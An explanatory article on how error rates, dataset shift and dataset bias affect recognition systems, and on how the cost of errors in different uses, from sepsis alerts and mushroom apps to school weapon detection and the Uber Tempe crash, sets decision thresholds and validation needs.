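# How error costs set the tolerance for dataset shift and bias, and how much validation an AI system needs

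## Recognition errors, dataset shift and dataset bias

Recognition systems are computer programs that assign inputs to categories. They might match a face in a photograph to a name, label a camera frame "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", or label a patient's record "likely sepsis" or "unlikely". Developers build most of them by machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a mathematical function to a dataset of examples that people have already labelled. Every such system makes mistakes, and developers estimate how often by running it on labelled examples. The estimate holds for the people and conditions in those examples, which usually differ somewhat from those in actual use. How much the difference matters depends on the consequences of a mistake in that use.

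### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The simplest recognition system is a binary classifier, which answers one yes-or-no question. It computes a score from the input, with higher scores indicating stronger signs that the target is present. Someone then has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which users treat the output as positive. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how serious a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

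A hospital alarm makes the arithmetic concrete. Epic Systems, a US vendor of electronic health records, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a condition in which infection leads to organ failure, from 0 to 100. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's second version at four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the hospital visits they analysed involved sepsis, and a threshold of 14 caught 60% of those. Scaled to 1,000 visits and rounded, the Michigan figures look like this:

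| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 (true positives) | 163 (false positives) | 188 |
| No alert | 16 (false negatives) | 796 (true negatives) | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the condition is present, here 41 in 1,000. The false negative rate is the share of these cases that the system misses: 16 of 41, or about 40%. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that the system flags: 163 of 959, or 17%. Medical papers usually give the complements, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%. Because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones, a false positive rate of 17% produces more than six false alarms for every true one, and only 13% of alerts are correct. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these errors. The model is right in 82% of visits, but a rule of never raising an alert would be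 right in 96% and detect no sick patients.

Prevalence alone can change how often an alert is correct. If both error rates stayed the same in a hospital where 20 visits in 1,000 involved sepsis, the model would raise 12 true alerts and 167 false ones, and the share of correct alerts would fall to about 7%.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, matters to users who want a probability from the score as well as a ranking. For example, if a model assigns a group of patients an average probability of 0.4, then 40% of such patients should have the condition (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022, *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*). Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to score cases above non-cases. Researchers usually express discrimination as a c-statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen case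 scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A c-statistic of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model can keep one of these properties and lose the other. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, it predicted an average mortality of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% when 2.8% died. Its c-statistic moved between 0.79 and 0.85 over those years, with no systematic decline. A hospital that used EuroSCORE only to rank patients would have noticed little change, but one that refused surgery above a fixed predicted risk would have turned away more and more people who were likely to survive.

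### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it processes in use. If *X* is the input and *Y* is the true category, shift means that their joint probability distribution, *P(X, Y)*, has changed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes three kinds of shift, following a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues.

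In covariate shift the inputs change, while the relation between input and category, *P(Y | X)*, stays the same. An app that names trees might learn from photographs of summer foliage and then receive pictures of bare branches in November. Whether its errors increase depends on how well the fitted function holds for inputs unlike those it learned from. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, tested this by predicting which participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked. Models trained on younger people did worse on older people than models trained on older people. A flexible model outperformed a linear one with or without the shift, contrary to the common intuition that simple models perform better under shift.

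In prior probability shift, the prevalence of each category, *P(Y)*, changes, but the distribution of features within each category, *P(X | Y)*, stays the same. Influenza causes much the same cough in January as in July, but far more coughing people have it in January. This is the easiest kind of shift to correct, because when the new prevalence is known, Bayes' rule converts the old probabilities into new ones without retraining. Suppose a sepsis model was built on a dataset in which half the patients had sepsis, and it gives a patient a probability of 0.5. The patient's record is then equally likely with or without sepsis, so on a ward where prevalence is 4.1% the corrected probability is 0.041.

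Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and category. A message about a missed parcel was once good evidence of a missed parcel, but after fraudsters began to copy the format, the same words pointed to fraud. A spam filter trained on older mail would let the fraudulent messages through. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports a serious case in which the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alarms. Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients, and fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before.

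Real dataset shifts seldom involve only one kind of change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note that an epidemic raises the prevalence of a disease while mutations and partly effective vaccines alter its symptoms, so both *P(Y)* and *P(X | Y)* change. Finlayson's group traces shift to changes in technology, population and behaviour, with everyday examples such as a software update that redefines a variable, a city hospital that takes over rural practices, and a celebrity's diagnosis that sends people with few or no symptoms to the doctor.

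### Where dataset bias comes from

A dataset is biased when it systematically misrepresents the people, things or conditions it stands for. Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) made the problem prominent in image recognition with a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier must identify which collection a picture came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier could only guess. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the game with three much larger and more varied collections, and a modern neural network identified the right one for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33% for guessing. The result proves that the collections differ in consistent ways, but not that any of those differences would cause an error that someone cares about.

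Sampling is the most familiar source of bias. The 2017 Data Science Bowl asked entrants to predict from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. Dockès and colleagues point out that the people in the dataset had to be smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. A winning entry might therefore misclassify signs of another disease as cancer when used on ordinary patients. More scans from the same source would not help, since they would leave out the same people. Image collections can also have capture bias, which *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) attributes to the collectors' habits in choosing cameras, viewpoints and lighting.

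Labels are another source, because they often record somebody's judgement. Van Calster and colleagues cite an exercise in which seven expert radiologists marked the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. A system trained on one reader's labels learns that reader's habits, and if the same reader also labels the test images, the measured error rate will not show this.

Bias is hardest to see when a model relies on cues that work only in the training data. Van Calster's group describes a neural network trained to detect fractures on hip X-rays. Its c-statistic was 0.78 on test images from the same hospitals. This dropped to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the apparent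 skill came from circumstances that accompanied fractures in those hospitals. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) recounts how Model and Shamir looked for the same fault in collections of object photographs by cutting out a small patch of background that contained no part of the object. A classifier that can still name the object from such a patch is relying on something other than the object.

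Dataset bias and dataset shift are often the same problem. A biased sample differs from the population the system will serve, so the system faces shift from its first day of use, even if nothing in the world has changed. The kind of shift depends on how the sample was selected. Dockès and colleagues simulated a model that estimates tumour volume from CT images, whose appearance also depends on the dose of a contrast agent. If researchers discard noisy images, the mix of images changes but the relation between image and volume stays the same, which is covariate shift. If patients on a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, the same image corresponds to different volumes in the dataset and in the clinic, so the model learns a relation that is wrong for its users. Giving extra weight to under-represented examples can correct some of these distortions, but it cannot make up for a group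 that is missing entirely, such as women in a dataset of men.

Dataset shift and dataset bias can each occur without the other. Researchers built models to predict kidney injury from 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals. The models increasingly overestimated the risk in the years up to 2012, as the patients changed and the injury became rarer. Even models built on an unbiased sample from 2003 would have become less accurate. Conversely, if hospital staff make the same coding mistake in the training records and in daily work, the dataset is biased although nothing has shifted.

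### Held-out tests, external validation and live use

Developers usually test a system during development by setting aside part of the dataset, often at random, building the system on the rest, and measuring its errors on the held-out part. (Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held out each time.) The test exposes overfitting, in which a function matches quirks of the training examples and fails on new ones, but it cannot expose a bias that both parts share or a future shift. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the two parts "independent" because they come from one source. The hip-fracture network scored 0.78 on such a random split, where the shortcuts that had worked in training also worked in the test.

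External validation tests a finished system on data from a population or place not used to build it. Medical researchers also count data from a later period at the same place. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, according to Van Calster and colleagues, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike, and so harder to rank by risk, so not all of it reflects faults in the models.

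A single external test samples only one place at one time. Researchers who checked a model of Covid-19 deaths in 24 cohorts from 16 countries found an average of 0.65 deaths for every one predicted. For a new cohort, that ratio could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. Separate datasets can also share a flaw. Dockès and colleagues warn that severely ill patients may be hard to recruit everywhere. Every study would then have too few of them, and agreement between studies would not reveal the problem. Van Calster's group concludes that nobody should call a prediction model "validated" once and for all.

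Observing a system in live use tests it on the cases it is meant to handle. For new clinical settings, Finlayson and colleagues suggest starting with a silent run, in which the system computes scores but clinicians do not see them. Live data also reveal local conditions that no outside dataset contains. In a study of 227,091 visits by Wong and colleagues, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. The share of correct alerts ranged from 13% to 26% across the four health systems. Once staff can see the output, hospitals can also observe how they react to it. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists who relied too much on a computer aid for mammograms and became worse at detecting disease.

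Error counts from live use can also be wrong. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient in time and the illness never develops, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. Except in a silent run, errors have already reached someone by the time observers count them.

Investigators who look closely enough will nearly always find that the data in use differ from the data in development, whichever test they choose. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore separate harmful shifts from benign ones, which barely change performance. Their monitoring method raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that the error measure has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The method does not determine that tolerance, so someone still has to decide how large a rise in error matters in a photo album, a police search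 or a moving car, and how hard to look for it.

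## What a recognition error costs in different uses

A wrong output causes harm when a person or machine acts on it, or when reading it hurts somebody. The error cost is the harm done by one error of a given kind in a given use, whoever bears it. Estimating it requires tracing what happens after the output appears and answering the same five questions for every use. How severe is the worst credible result? Who bears it? How often do situations arise where an error could do damage? Will anyone notice the error in time? Can they undo its effects?

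The severity question is about the worst credible result because an average over many harmless errors can hide a rare death. Whether anyone notices an error in time depends on the people and procedures around a system as well as on the system itself. Suppose checking an output costs *r*, people catch a wrong one in time with probability *d*, and an uncaught one does average harm *h*. The average cost of an error is then *r* + (1 − *d*)*h*. If *r* is small, removing a check that catches 90% of errors raises this cost about tenfold, as much as making the harm ten times worse would.

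The table lists answers to the questions for five uses. Mushroom identification and speech-to-text each have two rows because people do different things with the same output.

| Use | Costlier error | Worst credible result | Who bears it | How often the situation arises | Will anyone notice in time? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo tagging | False positive, if the label insults | Humiliation | The person pictured | With every upload | Only after the label appears | The label is, the insult is not |
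| Mushrooms, nature diary | Neither | A wrong record | The diarist and later users of the record | On every outing | Often, by comparing reference pictures | Yes |
| Mushrooms, kitchen | False negative for poison | Liver failure or death | Everyone who eats the meal | When someone cooks an unfamiliar find | Often not before symptoms begin | Sometimes, in hospital |
| Speech-to-text, messages | Either | A misunderstanding | Sender and recipient | Many times a day | Usually, if the sender rereads | Yes |
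| Speech-to-text, clinical notes | Either | Wrong treatment | The patient | At every transcribed consultation | Only if someone checks the note | The note is, the treatment may not be |
| Weapon detection in schools | Both | A missed shooting, or police shooting a student | Students and staff | False alarms often, guns rarely | Reviewers have a few minutes at most | No |
| Obstacle detection in a car | Both | Death | People inside and outside the car | Throughout every journey | Within seconds or not at all | No |

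### Photo tagging

Photo services attach labels such as "dog" or "beach" so that people can search their albums. A false positive puts a stray picture among the results, and the owner can ignore it or delete the label. A false negative leaves a picture out of the results, which the owner may never notice, but the picture is still in the album. In both cases the owner loses a little time, and nobody else acts on the label.

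The harm from a recognition error depends on who is using the system. Labeling a cousin's photo with the wrong name is a nuisance at home, but the same mistake in a police search could send officers to the wrong person's home.

### Mushrooms in a diary and in a kitchen

The Czech news article *Aplikace na houby v telefonu se v testech umí splést* (iDNES.cz) distinguishes between two questions a mushroom app can answer, "What might it be?" and "Can I eat it?". For someone keeping a nature diary, a few candidate names are a useful start. In the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a public recording scheme, users upload a picture, receive a list of probable species and compare their find with reference photographs. If they still choose the wrong species, the result is a wrong entry, which an expert can correct later.

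A cook who asks whether the mushroom is edible relies on more steps of inference. Experts cited in a Chinese news report, *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张, 2026), explain that an app compares the picture with labelled photographs, picks a species and then looks up whether that species is poisonous. The app can pick the wrong species because some deadly mushrooms closely resemble edible ones, and a photograph can omit the features that separate them, such as the base of the stem or the smell.

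The harm from a recognition error can be severe and slow to show. Global Times' *Boy almost dies after family eats poisonous mushrooms* describes a Chinese family who picked wild mushrooms, received a "non-toxic" result from an app and ate them. All three fell ill. The nine-year-old son's symptoms eased after his mother made him vomit, and he went to bed without seeing a doctor. The next day he was in intensive care with acute liver failure, and he recovered after eight days in hospital. The medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* warns that false reassurance from apps may also lead people to put off seeking care.

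Most mushroom poisonings are much milder than the worst cases. ČT24's *Aplikace označila jedovatou muchomůrku za jedlou. Lékaři varují před houbařením s AI* reports that the Czech poison information centre handled 546 calls about suspected mushroom poisoning in September and October of one season, up from 326 a year earlier, and that 479 of these cases were mild. Doctors in Prague had treated a patient who ate a death cap after an app recommended it as edible, but the figures do not show that apps caused the rise in calls. For the United States, Claypool's *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation* cites poison-centre data with about 7,400 mushroom poisonings a year and 52 deaths over roughly two decades. A person deciding whether to trust an app has to consider both the typical harm from a mistake and the worst.

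Published tests of these apps mostly measure how often they name the wrong species. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, published in 2023, tested three apps on 78 specimens that an expert had identified. The best app correctly named 49% of all specimens and 44% of the poisonous ones. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, in the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, describes a later test of 12 tools using more than 100 photographs. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, and the worst more than nine times in ten. Accuracy fell sharply when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, which is common in a wood. According to the same article, the tools compute a ranked list of probabilities but display only one name, so users cannot see how doubtful the answer is.

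These error rates suit the diary better than the kitchen. Confusing two edible species spoils a diary entry but not a dinner, and confusing two poisonous species also does no harm if the cook throws both away. FungiCLEF, an annual competition in fungus recognition, has addressed this by scoring entries on cost as well as on species names. The organisers of the 2023 edition asked entrants to minimise "the danger to human life", as ImageCLEF's *FungiCLEF 2023* puts it. Picek, Šulc and Matas, in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, give the weights for the following year:

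- 100 for classifying a poisonous species as edible
- 1 for classifying an edible species as poisonous
- 0 for any answer that gets edibility right, even if it names the wrong species

Averaging these weights over all observations gives the expected cost per decision. If "poisonous" is the positive class, a false negative has 100 times the weight of a false positive.

Different teams won on plain error and on weighted cost. The entrant Jack Etheredge had the lowest plain error, with 24.0% of observations wrong. The team upupup got 37.7% wrong but had the lowest weighted cost, at 0.072 per observation, which allows at most about 7 errors of mistaking poisonous for edible in 10,000 observations. The team chirmy came second on plain error, with 26.9%, but its weighted cost was 0.396, which allows up to about 40 such errors. Teams could submit a different system for each measure, so these figures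 compare teams rather than single models.

The organisers chose the number 100 for their benchmark and did not derive it from the cost of poisoning. If a discarded meal is worth €10, the ratio implies an average of €1,000 per poisoning, which would hardly cover the boy's eight days in hospital. *FungiTastic* (Picek, 2025) uses the same weights for a newer benchmark, so the figure may spread by convention. The 2025 competition instead used top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right species is among the first five suggestions (*Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification*, 2025). That is reasonable for a diary, but a list that includes both a death cap and an edible species would be little help to a cook.

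### Speech-to-text in messages and clinical notes

Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, sometimes produces fluent sentences that nobody spoke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran the model on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, whose recordings include people with aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech or language. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences absent from the audio. Of these fabrications, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence, invented associations or implied false authority.

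Someone dictating a text message can usually delete an invented sentence before sending, or explain it in a second message if they miss it. Invented text is often easy to spot, at least when the recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) gives typical examples such as repeated acknowledgements, subtitle-style phrases and applause markers. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) provides a list of the most common of these outputs, which software can use to find and remove them.

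In a clinical note the same sentence can affect treatment. The next doctor to read the note may not have been in the room and may have no reason to doubt it. If the clinic has deleted the recording, nobody can check the note against it. Any harm falls on the patient, who may never see the note. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can recognise and filter out most text invented during speech. This is plausible for a sentence about violence in a note about a sore knee, but less so for an invented symptom or an extra week of medication. The 38% figure does not measure clinical danger, because it counts only passages that are harmful in themselves, and a passage that would be harmless in a message can mislead a doctor.

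The usual accuracy measure, word error rate, does not distinguish these cases. It is the number of words a system inserts, drops or replaces, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a system drops the word "no" from "no allergy to penicillin" in a 500-word note, the word error rate is 0.2%, the same as if it had dropped an "um". The dangerous error here is a missing word, but in Koenecke's study it was added text, so a clinic has to guard against both.

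The rate of invented text also depends heavily on the recording. Koenecke's group found more inventions for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia, so the people most exposed to the error are among those least able to catch and correct it. One test cited in *Hallucination Space Projection* found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of inputs that contained no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% for the same model on its own test set, reduced to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals. None of these figures is an error rate for medical consultations, which mix speech with silence and background noise. The remaining 27% might be tolerable for someone who rereads each message, but a clinic would still need a person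 to check the notes.

### Weapon detection on school cameras

Baltimore County, Maryland, connects its school cameras to Omnilert software that searches the images for guns. When the software flags an object, trained safety staff review the picture and either confirm the alert, which brings in the police, or cancel it. On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice and had been holding a crisp packet.

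Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and reviewers had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and searched for a weapon, but there was none.

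The human check caught the error but did not stop it from reaching the students. The Baltimore Banner reports that, according to the state's inspector general for education, fifteen people had received the notification. The principal opened it in a text message and enlarged the image, and the inspector general found that a user doing this could overlook the later message cancelling the alert. By this account, the principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police. The students have since sued, and WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that they allege the principal overrode the cancellation. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand and found no bias in the software, a conclusion that Allen's grandfather disputes.

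Officers found within minutes that there was no gun, but Allen went into therapy and avoids the benches where police detained him. It could have ended worse, because armed officers who expect a gun may shoot someone who runs or reaches into a pocket.

Omnilert defends its readiness to raise alerts by saying that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which was using Omnilert's software, shot and killed a 16-year-old girl and wounded another student before killing himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the gun was not visible to the cameras running the software. A more sensitive classifier would therefore not have helped, but for the people in the cafeteria the result was the same as a false negative.

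A missed gun can do more harm than a false alarm, but false alarms are far more frequent. The Baltimore County software has produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required staff to notify police. The students' lawyer claims that the county has 12 false positives a day. If he is right, and staff correctly dismiss 999 of every 1,000, police would still respond to about four false alarms a year. Human review has also let errors through elsewhere. In *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, Jacobs describes a middle school where analysts at the vendor ZeroEyes review alerts before anyone calls the police. Police and administrators still responded to a student carrying a clarinet.

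Even if a school knows that a miss is worse than a false alarm, it also needs to know how often the software leads someone to stop an attack before it can decide how many false alarms to accept. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in real schools, so their benefit is largely unknown.

### Obstacle detection and the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data.

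Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the software repeatedly changed her classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other". With each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

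The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, called action suppression. During the delay, the car did not brake while the system verified the hazard and looked for another path, unless the human operator took over. Uber said it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision, not just soften one. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

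The delay alone did not cause the death. When it began, avoiding the collision already required harder braking than the design permitted. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. It found that the rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

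False alarms are dangerous in a car, too. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents with test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these collisions to false alarms, but they show that a car braking for a phantom obstacle could be hit from behind. Missed obstacles and false alarms can both injure someone, and measures against one can make the other worse.

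Uber's design made sense only if the operator would catch what the software missed, which means a high *d* in the formula above. But the operator spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. Her supervision was much weaker than the design required, which made every missed or late detection more dangerous. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when this can only reduce the force of an impact.

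### Why stakes belong to the use

In the mushroom and speech cases, the model stays the same but people use its output differently. A mushroom app is as accurate in the kitchen as in the wood, but in the kitchen a wrong answer can put a child in hospital. Whisper may insert the same sentence into a message and a medical record, but only the one in the record can affect a patient's treatment. The NTSB reached much the same conclusion about Uber's software. Everyone expected an experimental system to have failings, so the danger from those failings depended on the safeguards around it.

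Which type of error is more harmful also depends on the use. A false negative is worse in the kitchen, while a false positive may be worse in a photo album if the label is offensive. In schools and cars, both can do serious harm. A single accuracy figure does not reflect these differences because it weights every error equally.

Total harm depends on how many errors occur and how harmful each one is. A more accurate model can reduce the total by making fewer errors of every kind, but it does not make the remaining errors less harmful. They may even become more harmful if users come to trust the system and stop checking it.

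An estimate of error cost has to include the uses that people predictably make of a product, even if they fall outside the developer's declared intended use or the terms of service. Some people will use an app described as a field guide to decide what to cook, and this is more likely if the screen presents one name as the answer than if it lists five candidates.

### Can any use be "low stakes"?

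People call uses like photo tagging, nature diaries and text messages low stakes. The label fits a typical error, but there are two reasons to doubt that it fits the whole use.

Small harms add up when a system makes many errors. Suppose a photo service labels a billion pictures and gets 1% of the labels wrong. If each mistake wastes two seconds of someone's time, the total is more than 5,500 hours. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that Evolv scanners process 14,000 entries each morning at 27 Baltimore City schools. About 30% trigger alerts, nearly all for items such as laptops and drink containers. If each of those roughly 4,200 alerts takes one minute to clear, students lose 70 hours every morning, not counting staff time.

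Adding up these minutes does not show that they equal a death or a serious injury. Many people would deny that enough brief delays could outweigh a life, and a minute taken from each of 4,200 students is easier to bear than 70 hours taken from one. The total does give a developer or a school a reason to pay for better accuracy, but a weaker reason to demand the safeguards of an automated car.

Scale has a more serious effect on rare outcomes, because a use that is low stakes for nearly every user can still cause severe harm every year. If one in a million answers from a mushroom app leads to a poisoned meal, a user can reasonably regard the risk as tiny, but a company that supplies ten million answers a year should expect ten poisonings in that time.

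The other reason is that a label can hurt people without causing physical or financial loss. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a Black friend "gorillas". Racists have long compared Black people to apes, so the label repeated a familiar insult, and deleting it could not undo that insult. The label also harmed other Black users, who could expect the same treatment from a product on their own phones.

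This case would barely affect an average error cost for photo tagging, because mistaking a person for a gorilla and mistaking a dog for a cat each count as one wrong label, and the second kind of mistake is far more common. The cost has to be assessed for particular labels and the people a system might apply them to. Google apologised and blocked the label "gorilla", accepting a false negative for every real gorilla in its users' albums to prevent one kind of false positive.

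## How costs set the decision threshold

Blocking a label outright, as Google did, is a crude way to trade one kind of error for another. Moving the decision threshold makes the same trade in smaller steps. With even a rough estimate of the cost of each kind of error, developers can calculate the best threshold and identify which changes in the data would make it wrong.

### Expected cost per decision

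Let π be the prevalence, FNR and FPR the false negative and false positive rates, and C_FN and C_FP the costs of one miss and one false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per decision is

> expected cost = π × FNR × C_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × C_FP

The first product is the chance that the target is present and the system misses it, multiplied by the harm of a miss. The second is the chance that the target is absent and the system reports it, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. The harms can be measured in euros, hours or severity of illness, as long as both use the same unit.

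The table compares the University of Michigan's sepsis alert with two policies that need no model, using three assumed cost ratios. The unit of cost is one false alarm.

| Policy, per 1,000 visits | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 9 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 41 | 0 | 41 | 369 | 4,100 |
| Alert at the model's threshold | 16 | 163 | 179 | 307 | 1,763 |
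| Alert for every patient | 0 | 959 | 959 | 959 | 959 |

The model's error rates are the same in all three columns, but the best policy changes with the cost ratio. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the hospital would do best to switch the alert off, because the alert prevents 25 misses but causes 163 false alarms. If a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, using the model has the lowest total cost. At 100 times, checking every patient costs less than accepting the model's 16 misses.

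Assigning zero cost to correct decisions is a simplification that can distort some comparisons. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a German credit dataset whose published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer (the lost profit) and 0 for both correct decisions. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. If refusal counts as 0 in both cases, a good loan earns 1 and a bad loan loses 5.

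Elkan compares a bank that has one customer of each of the four types with a bank that has four good customers who all receive loans. Their assets differ by 8, but the published costs give a difference of 6. This discrepancy affects comparisons between populations with different shares of good customers, which people often have to make when they measure the effect of dataset shift. It doesn't affect a choice between two policies for the same applicants, because it adds the same amount to both.

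### The threshold rule

Now take a single case in which the target is present with probability *p*. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the action is a mistake only if the target is absent. Not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is at least as good when the first is no greater than the second, which rearranges to

> act if *p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If correct decisions also have costs, Elkan's general version of the rule uses the cost of each error minus the cost of the correct decision in the same kind of case.

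Equal costs give a threshold of 1/2. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10. The FungiCLEF weights of 100 and 1 give a threshold of 1/101, so a cook who accepted them would throw away any mushroom with more than about a 1% chance of being poisonous. That policy would be right at those costs even if most of the discarded mushrooms were edible.

The threshold can also vary from case to case within one use. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 34%, but should refuse a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

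Some developers build the costs into training instead, by changing the proportions of positive and negative examples. To make a system with a built-in threshold of 0.5 act as if its threshold were 0.10, they would give negative examples one-ninth of their usual weight. Elkan proves the general formula but advises against relying on it, because rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. One model can then also serve several uses, each with its own threshold.

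The rule requires accurate probabilities near the threshold. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that calibration elsewhere does not matter for a single fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.10, a model can confuse 0.6 with 0.9 without changing any decision. The rule also assumes that each decision is independent. When an intensive care unit has four free beds, admitting one patient may exclude another, so doctors have to rank patients rather than rely on a fixed threshold.

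### Net benefit and the costs implied by a threshold

Medical researchers often report net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with the latter weighted by their relative cost, per case assessed:

> net benefit = π × (1 − FNR) − (1 − π) × FPR × (C_FP / C_FN)

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical study of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has a high-grade cancer. A test detects 40% of these cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other men. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9, or 0.03. This is equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men without any unnecessary biopsies. Taking a biopsy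 from every man has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9, or 0, the same as doing nothing.

Net benefit equals the prevalence minus the ratio of expected cost to C_FN, so at a given prevalence both measures rank policies in the same order.

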